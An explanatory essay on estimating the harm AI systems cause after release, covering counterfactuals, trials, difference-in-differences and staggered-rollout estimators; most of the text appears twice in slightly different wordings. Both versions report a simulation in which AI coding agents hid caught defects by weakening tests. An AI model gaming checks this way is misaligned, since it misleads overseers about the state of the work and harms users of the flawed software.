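# Measuring the harm that AI systems cause after release

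## What it means for an AI system to cause harm, and how the effect can be estimated

An AI system causes harm when it leaves a person, group or market worse off than they would have been without it. Measuring that harm after release is a branch of impact evaluation, the field in which economists, statisticians and medical researchers estimate how policies, drugs and products affect people. Researchers might ask, for example, whether talking to a chatbot makes people lonelier or whether pricing software raises petrol prices. Such questions are all hard to answer because nobody can observe what would have happened without the system.

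The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people or places without the AI system. Philosophers call the definition of harm based on this comparison the counterfactual comparative account. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies it to decisions, so that a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had nobody taken it.

The counterfactual sense of harm, in which an AI system harms someone only if they would have been better off without it, differs somewhat from everyday usage. If a man loses his savings to a scam that a chatbot wrote, the chatbot harmed him in this sense only if a scammer without a chatbot would have failed to take the money. If a screening program rejects a woman's job application and a human reader would have invited her for an interview, the program harmed her, even if she never learns that it exists.

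An estimate of harm also has to specify what "without the system" means. If one company withdrew its chatbot, many of its users would switch to a rival's, so the effect of that one product could be small even if chatbots as a whole have a large effect. He, Miller and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a study of open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They note that they compared these projects with normal practice at the time, which probably already included older AI tools.

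### Potential outcomes

The standard notation gives every unit i (a person, a firm, a whole region) two potential outcomes. Y_i(1) is what happens to the unit with the system, and Y_i(0) is what happens to it without. The effect of the system on that unit is

Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

and if Y counts something bad, such as frauds suffered, a positive difference is harm. The data only ever hold one of the two numbers. Somebody who used the chatbot has a Y(1) and no Y(0), and for somebody who didn't it's the other way round. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, start their survey of the methods from this gap, which statisticians know as the fundamental problem of causal inference. More data about the same person won't close it.

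Researchers can estimate the average difference between outcomes with the system and outcomes without it, which is called the treatment effect. This requires only a credible estimate of the average Y(0) among people who had the system, meaning the average outcome they would have had without it. Every design discussed here is a way to get that estimate.

An average effect can hide some of the harm a system causes. Suppose that 16 of every 1,000 people suffer a fraud with some system in use, and that 13 would have suffered one without it. The average effect is 3 more victims per 1,000. The system may have harmed three people and had no effect on the rest, or it may have protected all 13 people who would otherwise have been defrauded and exposed 16 others. The averages therefore establish only that the system harmed between 3 and 16 people per 1,000. Similarly, a system with an average effect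 of zero may still cause substantial harm if an equal amount of benefit offsets it.

### What complaints, incident counts and before-after comparisons leave out

Most of what follows uses an invented example in which a payments app adds an AI assistant in one region but not in another. Over the next year, reported fraud in the first region rises from 10 to 16 per 1,000 users.

A count of complaints would include some of those 16. Even if every complaint were accurate, the count would contain only Y(1), because people don't file complaints about the frauds they would have suffered without the assistant. It would also miss anyone who, like the job applicant, doesn't know that software was involved. A newspaper story about AI fraud can double the number of reports in a week, even if the amount of harm hasn't changed.

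Incident counts usually lack a denominator, since they record failures but not uses. Adding one gives a failure rate, but the rate can stay flat while the number of failures rises. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a simulation of software teams that release code to live users. In the simulation, when a highly capable team began using AI agents, failed releases rose from 0.31 to 0.41 per week, because the agents sometimes hid a defect that the tests had caught, for example by weakening the test, instead of repairing it. The share of releases that failed still barely changed, from 1.8 to 1.7 percent, but only because the team was also releasing more often.

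A raw count comes close to the right answer only when the outcome almost never happens without the system. Y(0) is then zero for almost everyone, so almost every case is an effect of the system. This is probably true when a payment agent sends a customer's money to an account number it made up. It is not true of fraud, loneliness, unemployment or high prices, which were all common before anyone released an AI system.

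A before-after comparison uses last year's figure as a stand-in for Y(0). In the payments example, this gives an estimated effect of 16 − 10 = 6. The estimate relies on the assumption that nothing else would have changed, which is hard to believe for anything with a trend, such as fraud, hiring or teenage mental health.

### Randomized trials

The obvious alternative is to compare people who have the system with people who don't. But people choose. If lonely people seek out chatbots, chatbot users will be lonelier than other people whatever the chatbots do. Write D = 1 for users and D = 0 for non-users, and E for an average. The raw gap between them then splits in two:

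gap = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0])

The first term is the effect on users, which the researcher wants to estimate. The second is selection bias, the difference that would exist between the two groups if nobody had the system.

In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the system, or who gives it up. Since this assignment doesn't depend on who is lonely, the two groups have the same Y(0) on average, the second term drops out, and the raw gap is the effect. The researcher doesn't need to know or measure what makes people lonely. This is why most rankings of evidence put trials at the top, and they are becoming more common for AI. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) cites several in medicine and one in criminal justice, and describes a growing recognition that predictive systems are interventions,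 for which accuracy alone is the wrong measure.

An experiment can usually randomize only who is offered an AI system, and some people turn the offer down. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't gives the access effect (also called intention to treat). This comparison is fair because chance decided who was in each group, whereas people who accept the offer may already differ from those who decline it. If the access effect is 2 extra frauds per 1,000 people and 40 percent of those offered the system use it, the effect on those users is 2 / 0.4 = 5 extra frauds per 1,000. This calculation assumes that the offer has no effect on people who don't use the system and that nobody gets the system without an offer.

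Trials have limits that matter more for AI than for drugs. Detecting rare harms requires large trials. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 16 and 13 frauds per 1,000, a trial needs about 25,000 people in each group. AI products also change after a trial. A drug is the same molecule five years later, but a developer may replace a model within months, and strictly speaking each replacement is a new treatment. *Bounding the Causal Impact* addresses this problem by reusing the old trial. It checks whether the new model's predictions would have been correct for the individual subjects of that trial, and uses the results to put bounds on the new model's effect. These bounds are less precise than an estimate, but obtaining them costs far less than running a second trial.

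### Difference-in-differences

Often nobody ran a trial. The assistant came out in one region and not in the other, for reasons of the company's own, and all that a researcher has is the record of what happened in both. Here is the full record, in reported frauds per 1,000 users:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the assistant | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Region without it | 9 | 12 | +3 |

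Fraud rose in the second region too, and the assistant can't have been the cause there. If fraud in the first region would have risen by the same amount without the assistant, the rate would have gone from 10 to 13 per 1,000. It rose to 16, so the assistant's estimated effect is 3 per 1,000, half of what the before-after comparison gave.

Difference-in-differences is the name for this: it subtracts the change in an unexposed group from the change in an exposed group. With 1 and 2 for the periods before and after,

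estimate = E[Y_2 − Y_1 | D = 1] − E[Y_2 − Y_1 | D = 0] = (16 − 10) − (12 − 9) = 3

Comparing the regions only after the release would have put the assistant's effect at 16 − 12 = 4 extra frauds per 1,000. That is one too many, because the first region already had one more fraud per 1,000 than the second before the release.

One number per region is weak evidence, because a single criminal gang moving into the first region that year could produce the same result. The usual margins of error assume many independent regions (or firms, or schools) in both groups, so that local events like this average out.

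### The assumptions, and which of them anyone can check

The step from 10 to 13 was an assumption, and it carries the whole design. Parallel trends is the assumption that both groups would have changed equally if neither had been exposed:

E[Y_2(0) − Y_1(0) | D = 1] = E[Y_2(0) − Y_1(0) | D = 0]

The left-hand side contains Y_2(0) for the exposed region, which nobody can observe. The assumption allows for the first region to have more fraud than the second for any reason that stays constant, such as an older population, but it rules out a difference that would have grown or shrunk without the launch. If the company launched where its app was gaining users fastest, and new users are easier to cheat, fraud would have risen faster there even without the launch.

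The estimate also depends on whether trends are assumed to be parallel in absolute numbers or in percentages. Fraud in the second region rose by 3 per 1,000, or by a third. If trends are parallel in percentages, fraud in the first region would have reached 13.3 per 1,000 without the assistant, and the estimated effect is 2.7 per 1,000. Both assumptions can't be true when the regions start from different levels, and data from only two periods can't show which is right.

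Researchers can partly check for parallel trends by looking at whether the regions moved together over several periods before the release. Most published studies do this, but Roth and colleagues describe three problems with relying on it. The tests often have little statistical power, so they can miss a worrying gap in noisy data. Publishing only the studies that pass introduces another distortion. And a study that fails may still provide information about the effect.

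They prefer methods that quantify the uncertainty. One is to assume that trends after the release diverged by no more than they ever did before it. If the yearly changes in the two regions had never differed by more than 1 per 1,000 before the release, the estimate of 3 becomes a range from 2 to 4. The true effect could be zero only if the trends had diverged by three times the largest earlier difference. Readers can dispute whether a divergence that large is plausible, but "the pre-trend test was not significant" doesn't give them a specific assumption to dispute.

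The second assumption is no anticipation, which textbooks define as the treatment having no effect before it starts. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, object that this wording only rules out effects that precede their causes. Researchers actually worry that people will respond to a planned treatment before it starts. For example, insurers in Pennsylvania seem to have changed their premiums before the federal government approved the state's expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program, because they knew that the state had applied. People can also respond to an AI product before its release, since companies announce products, open waiting lists and run previews. If fraudsters started practicing on the first region's users as soon as the company announced its assistant, the "before"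 figure of 10 already includes some of the harm.

Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, writes the two problems in one line:

true effect = estimate + anticipation effect − divergence in trends

If the announcement alone had added 1 fraud per 1,000 before launch, and trends were otherwise parallel, the true effect would be 3 + 1 = 4. But when regions diverge before a release, the data look the same whether people are reacting to the news or the regions were already on different paths. Fenaroli works out which combinations of these two problems would overturn a finding. She applies this to Medicare Part D, the American drug benefit for older people, which began two years after it was announced. Some patients had an incentive to delay buying medicine until the coverage began. Allowing for that makes the finding that drug spending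 rose less robust, but it still holds as long as trends diverged no more after the reform than in the largest divergence before it.

The third assumption is no interference, meaning that one person's or firm's use of a system doesn't change the outcomes of others, including the comparison group. Suppose the gang that learns to exploit the assistant in the first region uses its profits to defraud people in the second, and that without the assistant fraud would have risen by 1 in both regions, to 11 and 10. The assistant has then added 5 in the first region and 2 in the second, but the difference-in-differences estimate is still 3. It understates the harm in the first region and leaves out the harm in the second. Interference can also lead the estimate to overstate the harm, because if the criminals simply moved from the second region to the first, every relocated fraud would be counted twice.

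Researchers can't detect spillover in data from before the release, because there was no system yet to cause it, but they can sometimes compare unexposed places near the exposed ones with places further away. Randomizing individuals doesn't solve the problem if they affect one another. The usual remedy is to randomize whole towns or schools, so that most of the spillover stays within one group. When all the units compete in a single market, as with pricing software at German petrol stations, it's hard to find a comparison group that the system hasn't affected.

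### Staggered rollouts and the regression that can get the sign wrong

Companies often release a product to different groups at different dates, which is called a staggered rollout. This can help researchers, because groups still waiting for the product can serve as a comparison for groups that already have it. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that if the dates are random, the standard difference-in-differences estimate is unbiased for a particular weighted average of the effects. Usually, though, a company picks the dates for business reasons, and the estimate again depends on the parallel trends assumption.

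For years economists handled such data with a two-way fixed effects regression. It explains each outcome by a constant for the group, a constant for the period, and a single coefficient β for having the system:

Y_gt = α_g + γ_t + β·D_gt + error

With two groups and two periods, β, the treatment coefficient in a two-way fixed effects regression, equals the difference-in-differences estimate. In bigger datasets, β can be badly off when the effect changes over time, though people had assumed it would work just as well there. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2021) reports that regressions of this kind appear in 26 of the *American Economic Review*'s 100 most-cited articles for 2015–2019.

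For example, suppose an AI system causes 2 units of harm in a region's first period of use and 5 in its second, with no background trend. One region gets the system in period 2 and another in period 3.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Late region | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Between periods 1 and 2, harm rises by 2 in the early region and does not change in the late region, which does not yet have the system. The comparison gives 2, which is correct. Between periods 2 and 3, the late region gets the system, and the regression uses the early region as its control. Harm rises by 2 in the late region and by 3 in the early region, where the system's effect is getting worse. The comparison gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the system appears to reduce harm even though it harms everyone it reaches.

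Econometricians call this a forbidden comparison. In a layout like this one the regression takes the simple average of the two comparisons, (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, when the true average over the three region-periods with the system is (2 + 5 + 2)/3 = 3. In terms of the underlying effects, the formula in de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's survey becomes

β = ½ × (late region, period 3) + 1 × (early region, period 2) − ½ × (early region, period 3)

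and the last term has a minus sign. The worse the long-run harm in the early region, the *lower* the estimate. Had the harm reached 7 in the second period of use instead of 5, β would have been −0.5. If the effect stayed at 2 forever the problem would vanish, since the early region would stop changing and make a perfectly good control. But harms that build up, like dependence on a product or the slow decay of a codebase, are the ones that a regulator would most want to catch.

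The fix is to compare exposed groups only with groups that the system hasn't reached yet. In *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna estimate a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period, comparing its change since just before adoption with the change among the unexposed. They then average these effects, using weights that the researcher chooses. Another version, the imputation estimator, fits the group and period constants on unexposed observations alone and uses them to predict the exposed groups' outcomes without the system.

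In the two-region example, either method recovers the effect of 2 in period 2 but can't estimate the effects in period 3, because by then no region is left without the system. No estimator can make up for this lack of a comparison group. If a third region never gets the system and stays at 0 throughout, the separate effects come out as 2, 5 and 2, with the correct average of 3. The old regression's estimate also improves, but only to 2, because it gives zero weight to the harm of 5 in the second period of use.

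### How much the choice of estimator matters

With real data, researchers can't check an estimated effect against the true one. Alenezi got around this by simulating 5,000 software teams, about 70 percent of which adopted AI tools in one of three waves over a year. He ran each adopting team twice from the same random seed, once with the tools and once without, so the two runs were identical until adoption. In effect, he could see each adopting team's outcome both with the tools, Y(1), and without them, Y(0). The outcome was the change failure rate, the share of a team's software releases that go wrong and need immediate repair.

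| Method | Estimated rise in failure rate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 4.14 | |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator | 4.33 | 4.07 to 4.63 |
| Two-way fixed effects regression | 3.82 | 3.65 to 3.95 |
| Before-after, adopters only | 4.53 | 4.40 to 4.67 |

The regression underestimated the effect, as expected when effects grow after adoption. The before-after comparison overestimated it because defects were rising in all the teams regardless of adoption. Only the robust estimator's interval contains the true effect, though none of the errors is enormous. The simulation also favors difference-in-differences, because its teams share one background trend and don't influence each other. It therefore tests the estimators' arithmetic but not their assumptions.

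I think the sample-size result is more useful for anyone planning a study, though it also assumes perfect measurement. Twelve teams were enough to detect that AI tools made releases more frequent, but detecting the rise in failures took about 48. A company that studies only a dozen teams is therefore likely to see the benefit and miss the harm. Testing whether weaker teams suffered more took nearly 400 teams.

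## What it means for an AI system to cause harm, and how the effect can be estimated

An AI system causes harm when it leaves a person, a group or a market worse off than they would have been without it. Measuring that harm after release is a branch of impact evaluation, the field in which economists, statisticians and medical researchers estimate how a policy, a drug or a product affected people. Researchers might ask, for example, whether talking to a chatbot makes people lonelier or whether pricing software raises petrol prices. Such questions are difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened without the system.

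The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people or places without the AI system. The counterfactual comparative account defines harm relative to it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) states this definition in terms of decisions: a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it.

The counterfactual sense of harm differs slightly from the everyday one. A man who loses his savings to a scam that a chatbot wrote has suffered something bad, but the chatbot harmed him in the counterfactual sense only if a scammer without a chatbot would have failed to take the money. A screening program that rejects a woman's job application harms her in this sense if a human reader would have invited her for an interview, even if she never learns that the program exists.

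An estimate of harm must also specify what "without the system" means. If one company withdrew its chatbot tomorrow, many of its users would switch to a rival's, so the effect of that one product could be small even if chatbots as a whole have a large effect. The same issue arises in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which studies open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The paper notes that its comparison is with normal practice at the time, which probably already included older AI tools.

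### Potential outcomes

The standard notation gives every unit i (a person, a firm, a whole region) two potential outcomes. Y_i(1) is what happens to the unit with the system, and Y_i(0) is what happens to it without. The effect of the system on that unit is

Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

and if Y counts something bad, such as frauds suffered, a positive difference is harm. The data only ever hold one of the two numbers. Somebody who used the chatbot has an observed Y(1) and no observed Y(0), and for somebody who didn't it's the other way round. Statisticians know this gap as the fundamental problem of causal inference, and Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, build their survey of one family of methods around it. More data about the same person won't close it.

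Researchers can estimate the treatment effect, which is the average difference between outcomes with the system and outcomes without it. They need only a believable substitute for the average Y(0), the outcome without the system, of the people who had it, and a research design is a way of finding one.

A system can harm more people than its average effect indicates. Suppose that 16 of every 1,000 people suffer a fraud with some system in use, and that 13 would have suffered one without it. The average effect is 3 more victims per 1,000. The system may have harmed three people and had no effect on the rest, or it may have protected all 13 people who would otherwise have been defrauded and exposed 16 different ones. From these two rates, we can conclude only that the system harmed between 3 and 16 people per 1,000. Even if the average effect is zero, a system may have caused a good deal of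 harm, offset by an equal amount of benefit.

### What complaints, incident counts and before-after comparisons leave out

In an invented example, a payments app adds an AI assistant in one region but not in another. Over the next year, reported fraud in the first region rises from 10 to 16 per 1,000 users.

A count of complaints would include some of those 16. Even if every complaint were accurate, the count would reflect only Y(1), because people don't report frauds they would have suffered without the assistant. It would also miss people who, like the job applicant, don't know that software was involved. The count can also change for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a newspaper story about AI fraud that increases the number of reports within a week.

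Incident counts often lack a denominator, since they record failures but not uses. Dividing by uses gives a failure rate, but that rate can stay flat while the number of failures rises. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulated software teams that release code to live users. When a highly capable team brought in AI agents, the share of releases that failed barely moved, from 1.8 to 1.7 percent, but failed releases per week rose from 0.31 to 0.41. The number rose because the agents sometimes hid a defect that the tests had caught, for example by weakening the test, instead of repairing it. The share stayed about the same only because the team also released more often.

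A raw count comes close to the right answer only when the outcome practically never happens without the system. Y(0) is then zero for practically everyone, so nearly every case is an effect of the system. This is probably true when a payment agent sends a customer's money to an account number it made up. It isn't true of fraud, loneliness, unemployment or high prices, which were all common before anyone released an AI system.

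A before-after comparison uses last year's figure as a stand-in for Y(0). In the payments example, this gives an estimated effect of 16 − 10 = 6. The method assumes that the figure would have stayed the same without the AI system, which is hard to believe if it was already rising or falling.

### Randomized trials

The obvious alternative is to compare people who have the system with people who don't. But people choose. If lonely people seek out chatbots, chatbot users will tend to be lonelier than other people even if the chatbots do nothing to them. Write D = 1 for users and D = 0 for non-users, and E for an average. The raw gap between them then splits in two:

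gap = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0])

The first term is the effect on users, which the researcher wants to estimate. The second is selection bias, the difference that would exist between the two groups if nobody had the system.

A randomized trial is a study in which chance decides who gets the system, or who gives it up. Because the assignment doesn't depend on who is lonely, on average the two groups have the same Y(0), the second term drops out, and the raw gap is the effect. The researcher doesn't need to know or measure what makes people lonely. Randomized trials of AI systems are becoming more common. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) cites several in medicine and one in criminal justice, and describes a growing recognition that predictive systems are interventions and shouldn't be judged by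 accuracy alone.

Researchers can usually randomize only who is offered an AI system, and some people decline the offer. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't gives the access effect (also called intention to treat). Because the offers were random, the two groups differ only by chance in other respects. Comparing people who accepted with people who declined loses this advantage, since the two groups may differ in ways that also affect harm. Suppose the access effect is 2 extra frauds per 1,000 people and 40 percent of those with the offer use the system. The effect on those users is then 2 / 0.4 = 5 extra frauds per 1,000, provided that the offer doesn't affect people who ignore it and nobody gets the system without an offer.

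Measuring rare harms requires large trials. A trial needs about 25,000 people in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 16 and 13 frauds per 1,000 people. Unlike drugs, AI systems also change after a trial. A developer may replace a model within months, and strictly speaking each replacement is a new treatment. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* proposes reusing the old trial by checking whether the new model's predictions would have been correct for each subject in that trial, then deriving bounds on the new model's effect. These bounds are less precise than an estimate, but they cost far less than a second trial.

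### Difference-in-differences

Often nobody ran a trial. The assistant came out in one region and not in the other, for reasons of the company's own, and all that a researcher has is the record of what happened in both. In reported frauds per 1,000 users, it looks like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the assistant | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Region without it | 9 | 12 | +3 |

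Fraud also rose in the second region, which did not have the assistant. If fraud in the first region would have risen by the same amount without the assistant, it would have gone from 10 to 13 per 1,000. It rose to 16, so the assistant's estimated effect is 3 per 1,000, half of what the before-after comparison gave.

Difference-in-differences is the name for this: it subtracts the change in an unexposed group from the change in an exposed group. With 1 and 2 for the periods before and after,

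estimate = E[Y_2 − Y_1 | D = 1] − E[Y_2 − Y_1 | D = 0] = (16 − 10) − (12 − 9) = 3

Comparing the regions only after the release would have given an estimate of 16 − 12 = 4 extra frauds per 1,000 for the assistant's effect, which is too high by one because the first region already had one more fraud per 1,000 before the release.

One number per region is weak evidence of an effect, because a criminal gang moving into the first region that year could produce the same result. The usual margins of error depend on having many independent regions (or firms, or schools) in each group, so that chance local events average out.

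### The assumptions, and which of them anyone can check

The step from 10 to 13 was an assumption, and it carries the whole design. Parallel trends is the assumption that both groups would have changed equally if neither had had the system:

E[Y_2(0) − Y_1(0) | D = 1] = E[Y_2(0) − Y_1(0) | D = 0]

The left-hand side contains Y_2(0) for the exposed region, which nobody can observe. The assumption allows the exposed region to have more fraud than the other for reasons that don't change over time, such as an older population. It rules out a difference that would have grown or shrunk without the launch. For example, if the company launched where its app was gaining users fastest, and new users are easier to cheat, fraud would have grown faster there anyway.

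The estimate also depends on whether trends are assumed to be parallel in absolute numbers or in percentages. Fraud in the second region rose by 3 per 1,000, or by a third. If trends are parallel in percentages, the first region would have reached 13.3 per 1,000 without the assistant, and the estimate is 2.7 per 1,000. The two assumptions can't both be true when the regions start from different levels, and two periods of data can't show which one is right.

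Researchers can partly test the parallel trends assumption by checking whether outcomes in the regions moved together over several periods before the release. Roth and colleagues describe three problems with relying on such tests. They often have little statistical power, so they can miss a worrying difference in trends when the data are noisy. Continuing with a study only if it passes the test introduces a statistical distortion of its own. And a study that fails the test may still provide useful information about the effect.

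Some methods quantify the doubt about whether the two regions would have followed the same trend without the release. One method assumes that, without the release, the trends would have diverged by no more than they ever had before it. If the yearly changes in the two regions had never differed by more than 1 per 1,000, the estimate of 3 per 1,000 becomes a range from 2 to 4. A divergence three times the largest on record would be needed to reduce the estimate to zero. Readers can judge whether a divergence that large is plausible, which they can't do if a report says only that "the pre-trend test was not significant".

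The second assumption, no anticipation, is usually stated as the treatment having no effect before it starts. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, object that this only rules out an effect that comes before its cause. Researchers actually worry that people will respond to the plan for a treatment before the treatment starts. Insurers in Pennsylvania seem to have changed their premiums after the state applied to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program, but before the federal government approved the expansion. AI companies announce products, open waiting lists and run previews, so the same worry applies. If fraudsters started practicing on the first region's users as soon as the company announced its assistant, the "before" figure of 10 already includes some of the harm.

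Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, writes the two problems in one line:

true effect = estimate + anticipation effect − divergence in trends

If the announcement alone had added 1 fraud per 1,000 before launch, and trends were otherwise parallel, the true effect would be 3 + 1 = 4. When regions drift apart before a release, people may be reacting to the news, or the regions may already have been on different paths, and the early data look the same either way. Fenaroli works out which combinations of the two problems would overturn a finding. One application is Medicare Part D, the American drug benefit for older people, which began two years after it was announced. Patients had a reason to put off buying medicine until the coverage started. The finding that drug spending rose is less robust after allowing for this, but it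 holds as long as trends diverged no more after the reform than they had at their worst before it.

The third assumption is no interference, which means that one person's or firm's use of a system does not change the outcomes of others, including the comparison group. Suppose the gang that learns to exploit the assistant in the first region uses its profits to defraud people in the second. If fraud would have risen by 1 in both regions without the assistant, to 11 and 10, then the assistant has added 5 in the first region and 2 in the second, but the difference-in-differences estimate is still 3. It understates the harm in the first region and leaves out the harm in the second. Interference can also make the estimate too high. If the criminals moved from the second region to the first, and the regions are the same size, the estimate would count every relocated fraud twice.

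Researchers can't use data from before a release to detect spillover from exposed places to unexposed ones, because the system wasn't yet in use. They can sometimes compare unexposed places near the exposed ones with places further away. Randomizing individuals doesn't solve the problem if they affect one another. A common remedy is to randomize whole towns or schools, so that most of the spillover stays within one group. Where the units all compete in a single market, as with pricing software at German petrol stations, it's hard to find a comparison group that the system hasn't affected.

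### Staggered rollouts and the regression that can get the sign wrong

Companies often release a product to different groups at different dates, which is called a staggered rollout. Researchers can then compare the groups that have the product with those still waiting for it. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that if the dates are assigned at random, the standard difference-in-differences estimate is unbiased for a particular weighted average of the effects. More often, a company picks the dates for business reasons, and the estimate relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that the groups' average outcomes would have changed by the same amount without the release.

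For years economists handled such data with a two-way fixed effects regression. It explains each outcome by a constant for the group, a constant for the period, and a single coefficient β for having the system:

Y_gt = α_g + γ_t + β·D_gt + error

β equals the difference-in-differences estimate when there are two groups and two periods. With more groups or periods, it can be badly wrong if the effect changes over time, although people had assumed it would work just as well. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2021) reports that 26 of 100 highly cited *American Economic Review* papers from 2015 to 2019 used a regression of this kind.

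For example, suppose an AI system causes 2 units of harm in a region's first period of use and 5 in its second, and there is no background trend. One region gets the system in period 2 and another in period 3.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Late region | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Between periods 1 and 2, harm rises by 2 in the early region and does not change in the late region, which does not yet have the system. The comparison gives 2, which is correct. Between periods 2 and 3, the late region gets the system, and the regression uses the early region as its control. Harm rises by 2 in the late region and by 3 in the early region, where the system's effect is getting worse. The comparison gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the system appears to reduce harm even though it harms everyone it reaches.

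Econometricians call this a forbidden comparison. In a layout like this one the regression takes the simple average of the two comparisons, (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, when the true average over the three region-periods with the system is (2 + 5 + 2)/3 = 3. In terms of the underlying effects, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that

β = ½ × (late region, period 3) + 1 × (early region, period 2) − ½ × (early region, period 3)

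and the last term has a minus sign. The worse the long-run harm in the early region, the *lower* the estimate. Had the harm reached 7 in the second period of use instead of 5, β would have been −0.5. If the effect stayed at 2 forever the problem would vanish, since the early region would stop changing and make a perfectly good control. But harms that build up, like dependence on a product or the slow decay of a codebase, are the ones that a regulator would most want to catch.

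The fix is to use only groups that the system hasn't reached yet as the comparison. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna describe one version in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). They estimate a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period by comparing its change since just before adoption with the change among the unexposed, then average the results. Another version, the imputation estimator, fits the group and period constants on unexposed observations alone and uses them to predict the exposed groups' outcomes without the system.

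In the two-region example, either method recovers the effect of 2 in period 2 but can't estimate the effects in period 3, because by then both regions have the system. If we add a third region that never gets the system and stays at 0, both methods recover the separate effects of 2, 5 and 2, and their correct average of 3. The old regression's estimate also improves, but only to 2, because it gives the harm of 5 a weight of zero.

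### How much the choice of estimator matters

With real data, the true effect is unknown, so an estimate can't be checked against it. Alenezi avoided this problem by simulating 5,000 software teams, about 70 percent of which adopted AI tools in one of three waves over a year. The simulation ran each adopting team twice from the same random seed, once with the tools, giving Y(1), and once without them, giving Y(0). The two runs are identical until the moment of adoption. The outcome was the change failure rate, the share of a team's software releases that go wrong and need immediate repair.

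| Method | Rise in failure rate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 4.14 | |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator | 4.33 | 4.07 to 4.63 |
| Two-way fixed effects regression | 3.82 | 3.65 to 3.95 |
| Before-after, adopters only | 4.53 | 4.40 to 4.67 |

The regression underestimated the effect, as expected when effects grow after adoption, and the before-after comparison overestimated it, because defects were rising in all the teams regardless of adoption. Only the robust estimator's interval contains the true effect, though none of the errors is very large. The simulation also favors difference-in-differences, since its teams share one background trend and do not influence each other. It therefore checks the estimators' arithmetic but not their assumptions.

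The sample sizes are arguably the more useful result for anyone planning a study, even though they assume perfect measurement. Twelve teams were enough to detect that AI tools made releases more frequent, but detecting the rise in failures took about 48. A company that looks at a dozen teams will therefore probably notice the more frequent releases but miss the rise in failures. Testing whether weaker teams suffered more took nearly 400 teams.

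Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to find and re-run 1,430 regressions with staggered difference-in-differences designs, taken from 116 papers in ten economics journals. Switching to a modern estimator flipped the sign of the estimate in 12.0 to 14.9 percent of comparisons, but much of that is noise. Hull puts the probability of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 0.7 to 2.4 percent. The modern estimators are more robust, but their standard errors are 9 to 40 percent larger on average.

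That is fairly reassuring about economics. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) ran the same test on 355 specifications from 40 papers in business journals, which often study a platform entering new markets or launching a feature. The estimate changed sign in 18.0 to 25.1 percent of comparisons. The disagreements cluster in designs with no never-exposed group and in data where units enter and leave. The comparisons draw on only about 30 papers, so a single paper can shift the figures a good deal. Still, an AI release looks more like a feature launch than a minimum wage law, so the business figures are probably the better guide.

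The Cursor study by He and colleagues applies the modern approach to a real AI tool. It identified 806 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had adopted the editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. It matched these to 1,380 similar projects that never adopted Cursor and applied the imputation estimator. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30 percent and code complexity by 41 percent, and these increases lasted. A before-after comparison of the first month alone would have shown a large benefit. The study is limited because projects chose whether to adopt Cursor. Matching on the previous six months of activity adjusts for recorded differences,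 but it would not account for a project that adopted Cursor because its developers were about to rush out a major new version.

### Impact assessments

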